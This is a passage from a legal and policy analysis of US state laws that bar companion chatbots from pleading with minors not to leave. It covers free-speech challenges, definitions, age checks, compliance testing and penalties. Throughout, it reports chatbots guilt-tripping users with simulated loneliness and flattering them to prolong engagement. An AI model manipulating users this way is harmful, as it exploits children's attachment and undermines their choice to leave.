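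Operators can also cite recent cases about children's internet use. Most federal trial courts reviewing state limits on minors' access to social media have sided with the challengers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Arkansas, a court applied strict scrutiny to a law on exposing minors to content that promotes suicide. It assumed that the state had a compelling interest but found that Arkansas had not shown why its existing criminal laws were inadequate. Operators can argue that a ban on chatbot pleas would be harder to justify because it addresses a much less serious danger.

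### What the Garcia ruling decided

The states' most useful precedent on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the suit proceed despite the company's objection that the First Amendment barred it.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company still had to show that what its users received was protected speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but Conway found that it had not explained why the comparison held. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to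 a language model.

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises the last three words. She left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and she had heard no evidence, because at that point a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Her ruling concerned a claim for damages, not a statute forbidding particular words. It does not bind other courts, and the settlement in January 2026 ended the case without an appeal.

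Conway did allow claims that the app was a defective product if they arose from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of alleged design choices included failing to confirm users' ages and programming characters to use human mannerisms. A plea to stay is a human mannerism, which helps the states. But it consists entirely of words, and Conway noted that courts do not generally treat words as products.

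FIRE, a civil-liberties group, filed a brief arguing that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued the opposite before the ruling, on the grounds that a language model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose and that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author.

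The clinic's argument is strongest for a plea that nobody planned. It is weaker when an operator has written "begs the user not to go" into a character's description, or when a user has invented the character, because a person then chose what to express. This is awkward for the states, because evidence that an operator wanted its characters to plead strengthens the charge of manipulation but also makes the plea look more like human expression.

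The question remains open in other cases. In October 2026, a woman suing OpenAI over her husband's death in a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the company could not use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Addictive features in the social-media cases

Courts assess addictive design feature by feature, asking what each one expresses and how restricting it would affect users' speech. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have reached very different conclusions.

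| Feature or rule | Court's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling (Arkansas) | Users can reach the same posts by clicking for more | Restriction likely constitutional |
| Private accounts by default (California) | The rule ignores what posts are about | Likely constitutional under intermediate scrutiny |
| Hiding the number of likes (California) | The rule singles out particular content | Likely unconstitutional under strict scrutiny |
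| Timing of a platform's own notifications (injury suits) | Limits would change when and how much the platform publishes | Court dismissed these claims |
| Accounts for younger teenagers on platforms with addictive features (Florida) | The law defines platforms by their features, not their subject matter | Appeals court let the state enforce the law during the appeal |

The newest major ruling favours the states. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers have a view about cats.

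Some companion apps choose messages by predicting how users will respond, much as platforms choose which posts to recommend. If software like Chai Research's picks "I'll be so lonely" because it predicts that the user will reply, the operator has not expressed a view about loneliness.

However, a feed arranges posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes its own words. Users can still reach the same posts without a personalised feed or endless scrolling, but a ban on simulated distress removes the chatbot's message itself. These cases therefore support rules about how software selects messages more clearly than they support rules about the content of those messages.

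Appeals courts have been friendlier to the states than trial courts. The Eleventh Circuit found Florida's law likely constitutional, partly because it did not restrict those aged 16 and 17. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to Ohio's parental-consent law, though its judges disagreed on the reason. The Supreme Court left a similar Mississippi law in force during a challenge, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers would probably win in the end. A distress provision also covers older teenagers, but it is much less restrictive than any of these laws because children can still use the product.

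### Whether a plea is misleading commercial speech

The states can also argue from consumer law, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a state can restrict even commercial speech that is not misleading if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

It may be hard to show that a plea is commercial speech, which courts usually define as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. Some courts also ask whether the message is an advertisement, mentions a specific product and has an economic motive. "Unlock more messages or I'll have to leave you" easily qualifies, so Washington has a strong basis for defending its clause on spending to maintain a relationship as a regulation of commercial speech. But "I'll be so lonely" doesn't offer anything for sale, and a court could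 regard it as dialogue even if longer chats earn the operator money.

A false claim of loneliness does not automatically lose protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had lied about receiving a military medal, although the leading opinion accepted that governments can punish lies told for material gain. A state would want to show that children believed the chatbot and that the operator profited. Belief would be harder to prove because these laws require the operator to tell the child that the chatbot is a machine.

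### How the distress provisions would fare

If courts treat a plea as product design, they will almost certainly uphold the distress provisions in Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and Georgia, because protecting children from pressure by software is a legitimate aim and these rules plainly serve it.

If a plea is speech, the states will struggle to avoid strict scrutiny, because enforcing a ban on simulated loneliness requires checking whether a message expresses loneliness. If a count of likes is particular content, "Please don't leave me" surely is too. Washington could reply that its rule responds to a special characteristic of the medium. The Supreme Court accepted that argument when it applied intermediate scrutiny to a federal rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The legislature's finding that chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy" supports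 Washington's reply, but the cable rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast.

Under strict scrutiny, the interest a state chose to justify the ban would matter a great deal. Courts accept that protecting children's psychological wellbeing is a compelling interest, but *Brown* requires evidence that the forbidden speech causes the harm. A state might do better to argue that it is protecting a child's decision to leave, because the Harvard experiment offers more direct evidence for that argument. However, a judge might doubt that preventing an average delay of 26 seconds is a compelling interest.

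The provisions are narrow in some important ways. They restrict one kind of message at one moment and leave a chatbot free to discuss loneliness at any other time. Oregon restricts only "unsolicited" distress, so a teenager can still ask for a sad scene. Hawaii's rule would be harder to defend as narrow because it covers any output that discourages a minor from leaving, including a truthful reminder that an essay is due.

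A challenger would look for less restrictive alternatives, such as a setting that lets families switch pleas off. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington, used similar reasoning when it suggested that the state could encourage voluntary tools for hiding likes. Washington could answer that a child attached to a character is unlikely to switch off its pleas and that many parents would not know the setting existed.

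Challengers could also argue that the provisions leave out too much. In *Brown*, the Court objected that California had restricted violent games but not other violent media. The distress provisions ban pleas but largely ignore teasers, which are better at keeping people in a chat. Washington also exempts some video-game characters. A trial court applied strict scrutiny to a Virginia social-media law because it exempted services devoted to subjects such as news, sport and gaming.

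The distress provisions would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, because they serve a substantial interest and burden little speech. Under strict scrutiny, they would be at serious risk of being struck down, mainly because the evidence of harm is thin and less restrictive measures are available.

### Why New York's wider clauses are harder to defend

New York's S9051B restricts far more speech. It applies throughout a conversation and covers personal opinions, emotional appeals and suggestions that a fictional character has human emotions. Under *Brown*, fictional characters and their dialogue are at the centre of what the First Amendment protects. The state would have to explain why protecting children requires forbidding a chatbot from playing a cheerful Roman soldier in a history lesson.

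Such examples would help anyone asking a court to strike down whole clauses. In an overbreadth challenge, a court compares a law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones and can strike it down if too many are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court made these challenges harder in 2024 by requiring courts to examine a law's full range of applications. Challengers in New York could cite many doubtful applications, including to tutoring, creative writing and ordinary politeness. Washington's distress provision has fewer.

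Some of New York's clauses are easier to defend than others. The ban on deceiving minors about a chatbot's lack of sentience targets false claims about a product. The twelve-hour limit on using personal information restricts what the software can draw on, and courts have disagreed about such rules. One court upheld an Illinois biometric data law under intermediate scrutiny, while the Ninth Circuit struck down a law that stopped certain websites from publishing people's ages. A challenger would call the twelve-hour limit content-based because it covers only particular subjects, such as health and personal life.

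A rule on how software chooses its replies would be easier to defend than either state's approach. A legislature could forbid operators to select replies to minors, or train models to produce them, based on how likely the replies are to prolong a conversation. Inspectors could check the code and training records without judging the emotion in any sentence. The closest existing clause is Oregon's ban on reward systems that maximise a child's time on the service. But the proposed rule would not stop a model from making a plea it had learned from novels.

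### Whether operators can tell what is forbidden

A law can also be unconstitutional if it is too vague for people to know what it prohibits. Vagueness is especially serious in a law about speech, since companies may suppress lawful messages to be safe. The Ninth Circuit found that parts of California's design code for children were likely unconstitutionally vague. Those provisions restricted uses of data and dark patterns that were "materially detrimental" to a child, and the court objected that a business would have to judge the effect on every individual child.

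Critics made similar objections to the chatbot bills. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned Washington legislators before they passed their bill that compliance would be "a guessing game" (*Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, 2026). Its comment singled out the phrase "excessive praise", which it said would lead to disputes over tone, context and intent. It wanted legislators to rely on testable duties, such as disclosure and a crisis protocol, and to give operators that acted in good faith a limited defence.

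The objection is fair when applied to the clause on praise, but less so when applied to the distress provision. A tester can say goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times and count the replies that sound lonely or abandoned. Two of the Harvard researchers did much the same in their audit and agreed almost perfectly with each other. Washington's "reasonable measures" standard also leaves operators some room for mistakes.

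CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, raised broader objections in June to a draft of New York's bill that covered "advanced chatbots" and outputs that simulate companionship. It said the wording could include customer-service bots, language apps and tutors, and that a ban on encouraging children to isolate themselves might block basic public health warnings. It also predicted that the law would push minors towards unregulated foreign companion chatbots, and asked legislators to limit its protections to children under 13.

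The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, argued in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an AI tutor would be offering a personal opinion if it told a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer". The council also called the clause on optimising engagement "vague and circular", because a helpful answer can keep a user engaged too.

New York's legislators addressed some of these objections in the final bill. ABC News describes the signed law as covering companion chatbots, which should spare most shopping assistants and customer-service bots. But the clauses on opinions and engagement remain, and a general-purpose chatbot that counts as a companion might also be used for tutoring. The draft that CCIA read prohibited putting flattery ahead of a user's safety. The final version prohibits flattery outright, so operators no longer have to weigh it against safety,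 but the ban now covers harmless compliments.

Sponsors and supporters have mostly answered the claim that such laws go too far by pointing to the harm they want to prevent. The New York sponsor's memo says that simulated sadness exploits children's attachment, and Washington's findings emphasise minors' greater risk of dependency. These are reasons to regulate, but an operator cannot tell from them which sentences are lawful.

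Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, asked where ordinary responsiveness ends. Washington's law is fairly clear about this for farewells. A chatbot can be friendly as long as it does not act hurt when a child leaves. New York's text sets no comparable boundary. The state's attorney general could set one by regulation, but The Business Council objected that the power to add prohibited features would also create a "continuously moving compliance target".

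### Lawsuits against related laws

Technology companies went to court repeatedly in November 2026, but the reported suits concern social media and other websites:

- Meta, TikTok and Google challenged California's ban on addictive social-media features for children, which takes effect in January (Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).
- The trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring websites to display warnings written by the state (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*).
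- NetChoice also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

None of these suits challenges a distress provision, and no challenge to a companion chatbot law had attracted comparable coverage by early December. The industry may still oppose the chatbot laws, since companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect, and the distress provisions in Washington and Oregon and New York's broader rules do so only on 1 January 2027. Hawaii's ban on discouraging users from leaving has been in force since July, so an operator could already challenge it.

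The warning-label case could affect the notices that chatbot laws require. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own product. "You are talking to a machine" fits that standard well, while a warning that a product may damage mental health is easier to dispute. The disclosure rules are therefore probably safer from legal challenge than the limits on what chatbots can express.

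### Where federal pre-emption stands

Courts could also strike down the state laws without ruling on free speech. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly block states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption.

President Donald Trump's order of December 2025 did not pre-empt the chatbot laws, because a president cannot repeal state legislation by executive order. The order also exempted child-safety protections. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

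Congress could go further, and members considered several proposals in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as "related to AI development". A rule on how a finished chatbot answers a child might fall outside that phrase, while a rule on how companies train models would be more exposed to pre-emption, even though it is easier to defend under the First Amendment.

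The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws for children in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). When New York's governor signed S9051B in late October, ABC News still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

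The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, could also affect the state laws. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the version approved in committee would create a federal chatbot standard, but his summary does not mention a ban on simulated distress. A federal minimum would let states keep their stricter rules, but an exclusive federal standard could override their distress provisions without replacing them.

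## How operators must find minors, test their systems and answer for failures

The Oregon and Washington laws and New York's S9051B will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court or Congress intervenes. Marigold, an invented app, lets users chat with characters written by the company's staff or by users. The characters remember earlier chats and often open with a question such as "Do you feel better than yesterday?" The company has to work out whether each law covers Marigold, which users are under 18, how to stop the characters from pleading with those users, and what it will owe if the characters plead anyway.

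### Which products the laws cover

States define chatbots by their technology, by what they can do or by how companies deploy and market them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's definition is one of the narrowest. It covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by doing all three of these: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

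Marigold does all three. But if its characters waited for users to bring up their feelings, the company could argue that Oregon's law no longer applied, even if the characters still answered a goodbye with "Please don't leave me".

That change would not help in Washington. Hunton (2026) summarises the act as covering chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Washington exempts some assistants, but only if they neither sustain such a relationship nor produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A general-purpose chatbot with a memory could easily fail to qualify.

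New York's law goes furthest. The New York State Senate text covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", although the Associated Press describes the law as covering companion chatbots. A shop's chatbot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything unrelated to the shop, so one that also writes poems on request is not exempt.

| | Oregon | Washington | New York |
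|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal conversation | Human-like replies and a continuing relationship | Ongoing, adaptive conversation |
| Video-game characters | Exempt if limited to the game | Exempt if limited to the game | No specific exemption |
| Educational tools | Exempt if used solely for education | Exempt if narrowly tailored | No specific exemption |
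| Whose age matters | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Known minors, and all users of products directed at minors | Known minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked |

Even the narrower definitions leave some chatbots hard to classify. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) reports that both Oregon and Washington struggled to distinguish companion chatbots from customer-service bots that remember users and personalise replies. Because individuals can sue in both states, one of the first disputes to reach court could be over an ordinary company's customer-service bot.

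### The dispute over exemptions

Exemptions matter most to companies that put a chatbot inside a larger product, such as a search engine or a messaging app. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular Google and Meta products. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and some left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.

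Google had publicly supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused technology lobbyists of supplying bill text and using proxy groups to make it look as if there was local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google worked with lawmakers provision by provision and was consistent about what it wanted.

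Similar wording in six bills suggests coordination but does not prove who wrote it, and legislators often copy from other states. By September, national radio was covering the dispute. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempted some of their key products.

Some exemptions are reasonable. A chatbot that helps people use a spreadsheet is unlikely to make them emotionally dependent, and a small software company would gain little from building a suicide protocol for it. The case for exempting general-purpose assistants is much weaker, because most people who seek emotional support from AI use products that are not sold as companions.

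Tobey and colleagues found no exception for business or other narrow uses in the law Hawaii enacted. In Colorado, two exemptions depend on whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". Under rules proposed by the Colorado Attorney General (2026), relevant factors would include whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether its developers failed to address sycophancy. An assistant with a memory and a choice of personalities might therefore lose an exemption even if it is built into a search engine.

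Google also wants a federal law. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards for minors, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help.

### Which users count as minors

Marigold asks new users for their date of birth. A 14-year-old enters one in 2001, and three weeks later she tells one of the app's characters that she is dreading her ninth-grade biology test.

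In Oregon, the company now probably has "reason to believe" that she is a minor. An operator that processes thousands of such remarks would struggle to argue that they gave it no reason. In Washington, the duty applies if the operator "knows", and it is less clear that a company knows what is in chat logs that no employee has read. Before the bill passed, the Reason Foundation objected that this standard did not specify what steps operators had to take and would push them towards verifying ages. If Marigold is directed at minors, however, the company cannot rely on ignorance of a particular user's age.

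Some bills offered operators more protection. The version of Hawaii's bill that Transformer examined required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's protected only minors who held accounts, so it could have excluded a child using the free version without one. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI regulation, called such wording a "technical loophole".

New York's text is stricter, because an operator must give the restricted version to anyone whose age it has not checked. Although the text defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, an operator without that knowledge may provide the prohibited features only if it uses an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. The girl's false date of birth would not help the company, since it can rely on a user's own statement of age only when the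 user claims to be a minor.

The same rule affects adults. If a 40-year-old in Buffalo refuses an age check, the company must give him a chatbot that expresses no personal opinions and does not draw on what he said last week about his health or private life. The company also breaks the law if a character pleads with him to stay.

Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of all their users. Under the proposed rules, operators could not treat someone as an adult just because the estimate was inconclusive. They would also have to revise their estimates in light of new evidence, such as repeated talk of school or a user consistently playing the child in conversations. A sign-up form pre-filled with an adult's date of birth would count against the operator.

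### The privacy cost of checking ages

To identify which users are minors, operators have to check adults too. Bagchi argues that every method of verifying that a user is a minor invades privacy. If a company holds both a scan of someone's passport and a year of their intimate conversations with a chatbot, a leak could do that person great damage.

New York tries to limit the risk. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. The statute does not say that every user must pass several checks, although LaCasse describes this as verifying users by multiple methods.

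Colorado's draft would forbid operators to make a government document the only way to prove age. It lists several methods as generally accepted, including matching an identity document to a live photo, analysing the online history attached to an email address, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can confirm someone is over 18 without revealing their name or birthday. This answers much of Bagchi's objection, although some organisation must still verify the person's age first.

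An operator can estimate users' ages from their conversations without asking for identity documents, and it already processes the messages. But this gives the operator a reason to keep analysing what users say about school, parents and friends. In its *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), NetChoice asked Colorado for practical methods that protect privacy and free expression.

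Some age estimates will be wrong. Suppose Marigold has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 are minors, and its estimates are right for 90% of each group. It would give 2,000 children the adult version and restrict 8,000 adults. If it treated more users as minors, fewer children would get the adult version, but more adults would be restricted and have to provide evidence of their age.

### Recognising a goodbye and controlling the answer

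In Oregon and Washington, once Marigold has identified a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent pleas to stay. An operator can intervene both when the user indicates a wish to leave and before the character's answer appears.

A list of words such as "bye" and "goodnight" would catch many farewells but miss "Mum's calling me" and wrongly flag "My dad left without saying goodbye". A second language model can classify the message in context. The company could train it on examples of the three wishes in the statutes, which are to end the conversation, use the app less or delete an account. It should be able to recognise "I spend way too much time on here" as a wish to cut back, even if the child keeps chatting.

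The software must check for signs of crisis before it handles a farewell, so that a user who writes "bye" just after saying she wants to die gets the crisis protocol rather than a cheerful goodnight. For other farewells, the software can instruct the character to let the user go, then have a separate model check the draft reply for appeals to loneliness, guilt or abandonment. If the draft fails, the app can generate another or send a fixed line such as "Goodnight. Your story will be saved." An app that normally selects replies likely to prolong the conversation would also have to turn off that selection for farewells.

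A simple calculation shows what these checks can and cannot do. In the Harvard audit, about 8% of replies to goodbyes in five apps implied that leaving hurt the chatbot. Suppose Marigold's characters would plead that often without safeguards, its detector recognises 95% of goodbyes, and its filter stops 90% of the pleas that follow. The share of goodbyes that still receive a plea is

0.08 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.0116,

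or about 12 in every 1,000. If children say goodbye 50,000 times a week, they will see roughly 580 pleas. Better tools could reduce that number, but it's easy to see why Washington's legislators moved from an outright ban to reasonable measures.

If the company never let its characters express distress to minors, it would not need to recognise goodbyes. It would have fewer ways to fail and would come closer to meeting New York's rule. Its fiction would be duller, though, because a sailor's sister could no longer cry in the middle of a story.

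### Testing long conversations and user-made characters

Colorado provides the fullest official description of reasonable measures. Its statute forbids simulated emotional dependence but does not mention goodbyes. Under the proposed rules, one factor in judging an operator's efforts would be whether it regularly tests its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, including tests for "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement". This wording covers much the same behaviour as the distress provisions elsewhere, and it applies even when a child is not leaving. The factor would not make every such expression illegal.

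The draft's criteria also include whether safeguards still worked after a model update, whether the operator acted on users' reports, and how promptly it fixed weaknesses. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the department wanted to clarify how it would assess operators while leaving them flexibility and room to innovate.

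For Marigold, a serious test would vary four things:

- **The goodbye.** Testers should include hints, second and third goodbyes, and attempts to delete the account.
- **The length of the relationship.** The Harvard researchers said goodbye after four pairs of messages. Marigold should also test conversations hundreds of messages long, with months of stored memories, because the character has more personal material to use against the user.
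- **The character.** Staff can rewrite their own characters, but a user may invent one who is "terrified of being alone". The company needs to test such descriptions and make its instructions about minors override them.
- **The user's apparent age.** Sending the same messages from adult and teenage accounts would show whether the protections for minors actually switch on.

The number of tests also matters. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Flourish had no failures in 200 goodbyes in the Harvard audit, so its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, Marigold would need about 3,000 clean replies, and separate samples for its long conversations and user-made characters.

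Published benchmarks such as *EUDAIMONIA* and *CompanionSafe* can supply some of the scenarios. But a good score for the underlying model is weak evidence about Marigold's own characters, memories and filters, any of which can change the reply. The Harvard audit is a better guide to what an operator should measure, because it tested finished apps.

Colorado's draft would also turn memory off by default for minors. Unless someone changed the setting, a character could not mention a quarrel the child had with a friend last month. Marigold's characters would have less to use when pleading with a child to stay, but a shy boy would have to explain his problems again in each conversation.

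### What companies have already done

Some operators made changes before the new laws required them. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reports that OpenAI announced safety features for teenagers in September 2025, after the Raine family's lawsuit. That December, the company added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships. A companion that followed them would not make a child feel guilty about logging off for dinner. But the principles only describe an aim, and a regulator applying a reasonable-measures test would also want to know how often the model departs from them.

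On 29 October 2025, Character.AI took a more drastic step, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, with shorter limits to follow. This gave teenagers who were attached to their characters some warning, but less than a month. The company planned to keep minors on the platform by letting them create videos and stories with its characters.

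In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Character.AI and Meta had banned minors from their chatbots. In January, Kentucky had become the first state to sue Character.AI. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged that the company's app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse.

Removing the chat for minors prevents pleas to them more reliably than filtering replies, but only if the company identifies them as minors. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult product with none of the protections for children. Marigold would therefore need good age checks even if it decided to exclude minors.

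### What a failure could cost

Suppose a 14-year-old has spent $60 on a subscription, and her favourite chatbot character has pleaded with her on 40 evenings. A court finds that the company did not take reasonable measures.

In Oregon, she could sue for her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and for a court order to stop the behaviour. She would have to show that she lost money or property or suffered some "other injury in fact", which might include lost sleep. The act gives the state no enforcement power of its own.

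In Washington, both the attorney general and private individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but the act sets no fixed sum that individuals can recover per violation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists the remedies as actual damages, which a court can triple, court orders and legal fees. The consumer protection law compensates private plaintiffs only for injuries to their "business or property", so guilt and lost sleep would probably not count. If the girl could link the subscription to the pleas, she might recover $60, or $180 if the court tripled it. The right to recover legal fees is important because her lawyer's fees could easily exceed that amount.

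New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to compensate users and give up its profits. It can make the company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing its model could be worse for a company like Marigold than a fine.

The total depends on what counts as one violation:

| Method of counting | Oregon, minimum award if she wins | New York, maximum penalty |
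|---|---|---|
| One violation for the child | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| One violation for each of 40 pleas | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither statute specifies how to count violations. Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures, which suggests that one failure to do so is one violation, however many pleas follow. New York prohibits providing unsafe features to a user, and that wording fits counting by user better than by message. If 1,000 children were affected, even counting by user would expose a company to as much as $25 million in New York.

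Businesses have long argued that private rights of action encourage frivolous claims, and fixed damages make weak claims more attractive. But Jaisimha warned that an attorney general may lack the staff or budget to enforce a chatbot law. New York will run a website for complaints, which should help investigators find cases. However, a child who feels responsible for a character's loneliness may not think to report the chatbot.

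### How strictly Colorado will enforce its rules

Colorado's attorney general filed the proposed rules on 11 August 2026, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law did not require him to write rules, but his office thought operators needed them, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

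Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups objected to the short deadline and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise was undefined and would not bind future decisions. The chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules or, failing that, a formal chance to correct mistakes before enforcement.

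Child-safety advocates, including the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, asked for stronger rules instead. Wilson's *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (2026) reports that parents had already criticised the "reasonable measures" standard as too weak, and that they asked legislators to strengthen the law in 2027.

Operators must also file an annual report. Under the August draft, it must include the number of crisis referrals and the total number of conversations, so that officials can calculate a referral rate. It must also state how often the operator found sexual content shown to minors. For simulated dependence, the draft requires only a general description of the operator's methods. If operators also had to report how many times they tested saying goodbye to the chatbot, and in what share of those tests it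 pleaded with the user to stay, officials could compare operators on the behaviour the safeguards are meant to prevent.

### Inquiries and suits under existing law

Operators face legal risks beyond distress provisions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry can produce a report or prompt later cases but cannot itself lead to a fine. The companies' answers could show whether they noticed their chatbots' pleas and left them in place, which outside researchers cannot tell from counting pleas.

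Injured users can also sue under older laws. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes the usual claims: that the chatbot's design was unreasonably dangerous, that the company failed to warn about known risks, that it negligently released an inadequately tested product, and that it deceived families by marketing the product as safe. A plea to stay could support any of these claims, but the plaintiff would usually have to prove that it contributed to an injury. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) points out that rulings in such cases could set safety standards before Congress does.

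The largest state action so far relies on existing law too. The Associated Press reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the company responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. As of early December, the states had yet to prove their allegations.

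## Banning the behaviour, banning the product or auditing the operator

A 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot, "Goodnight, I have to sleep," and it replies, "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely without you." Washington's distress provision targets that reply but lets the girl keep using the app. Other lawmakers would keep her out of the app, audit its operator or give her parents more control. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for 2026. Their tracker lists access bans, audits and parental tools separately from rules on emotional behaviour.

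The best argument for a distress provision is that it lets the operator keep its product and its young users, and does not require an enforcer to prove that a plea made anyone ill. The provision's main weakness is that it covers only the end of a conversation that may have lasted two hours. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) identifies three layers of harm: missing guardrails, designs that create attachment and dependence, and damage to children's social development. A ban on pleas deals with a small part of the second layer.

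### Excluding minors: the GUARD Act

If attachment to a chatbot is itself the danger, stopping the chatbot from pleading with children to stay will not remove that danger. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that the harms come directly from chatbots' design, because they mirror users' emotions and try to agree with them. It calls for a ban on companion products, including AI "friends", "partners" and "playmates", for everyone under 18.

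The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would impose such a ban across the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and also meets one of two tests:

- It persistently suggests affection or attachment towards the user, or engages in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures.
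- It has a persistent persona and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

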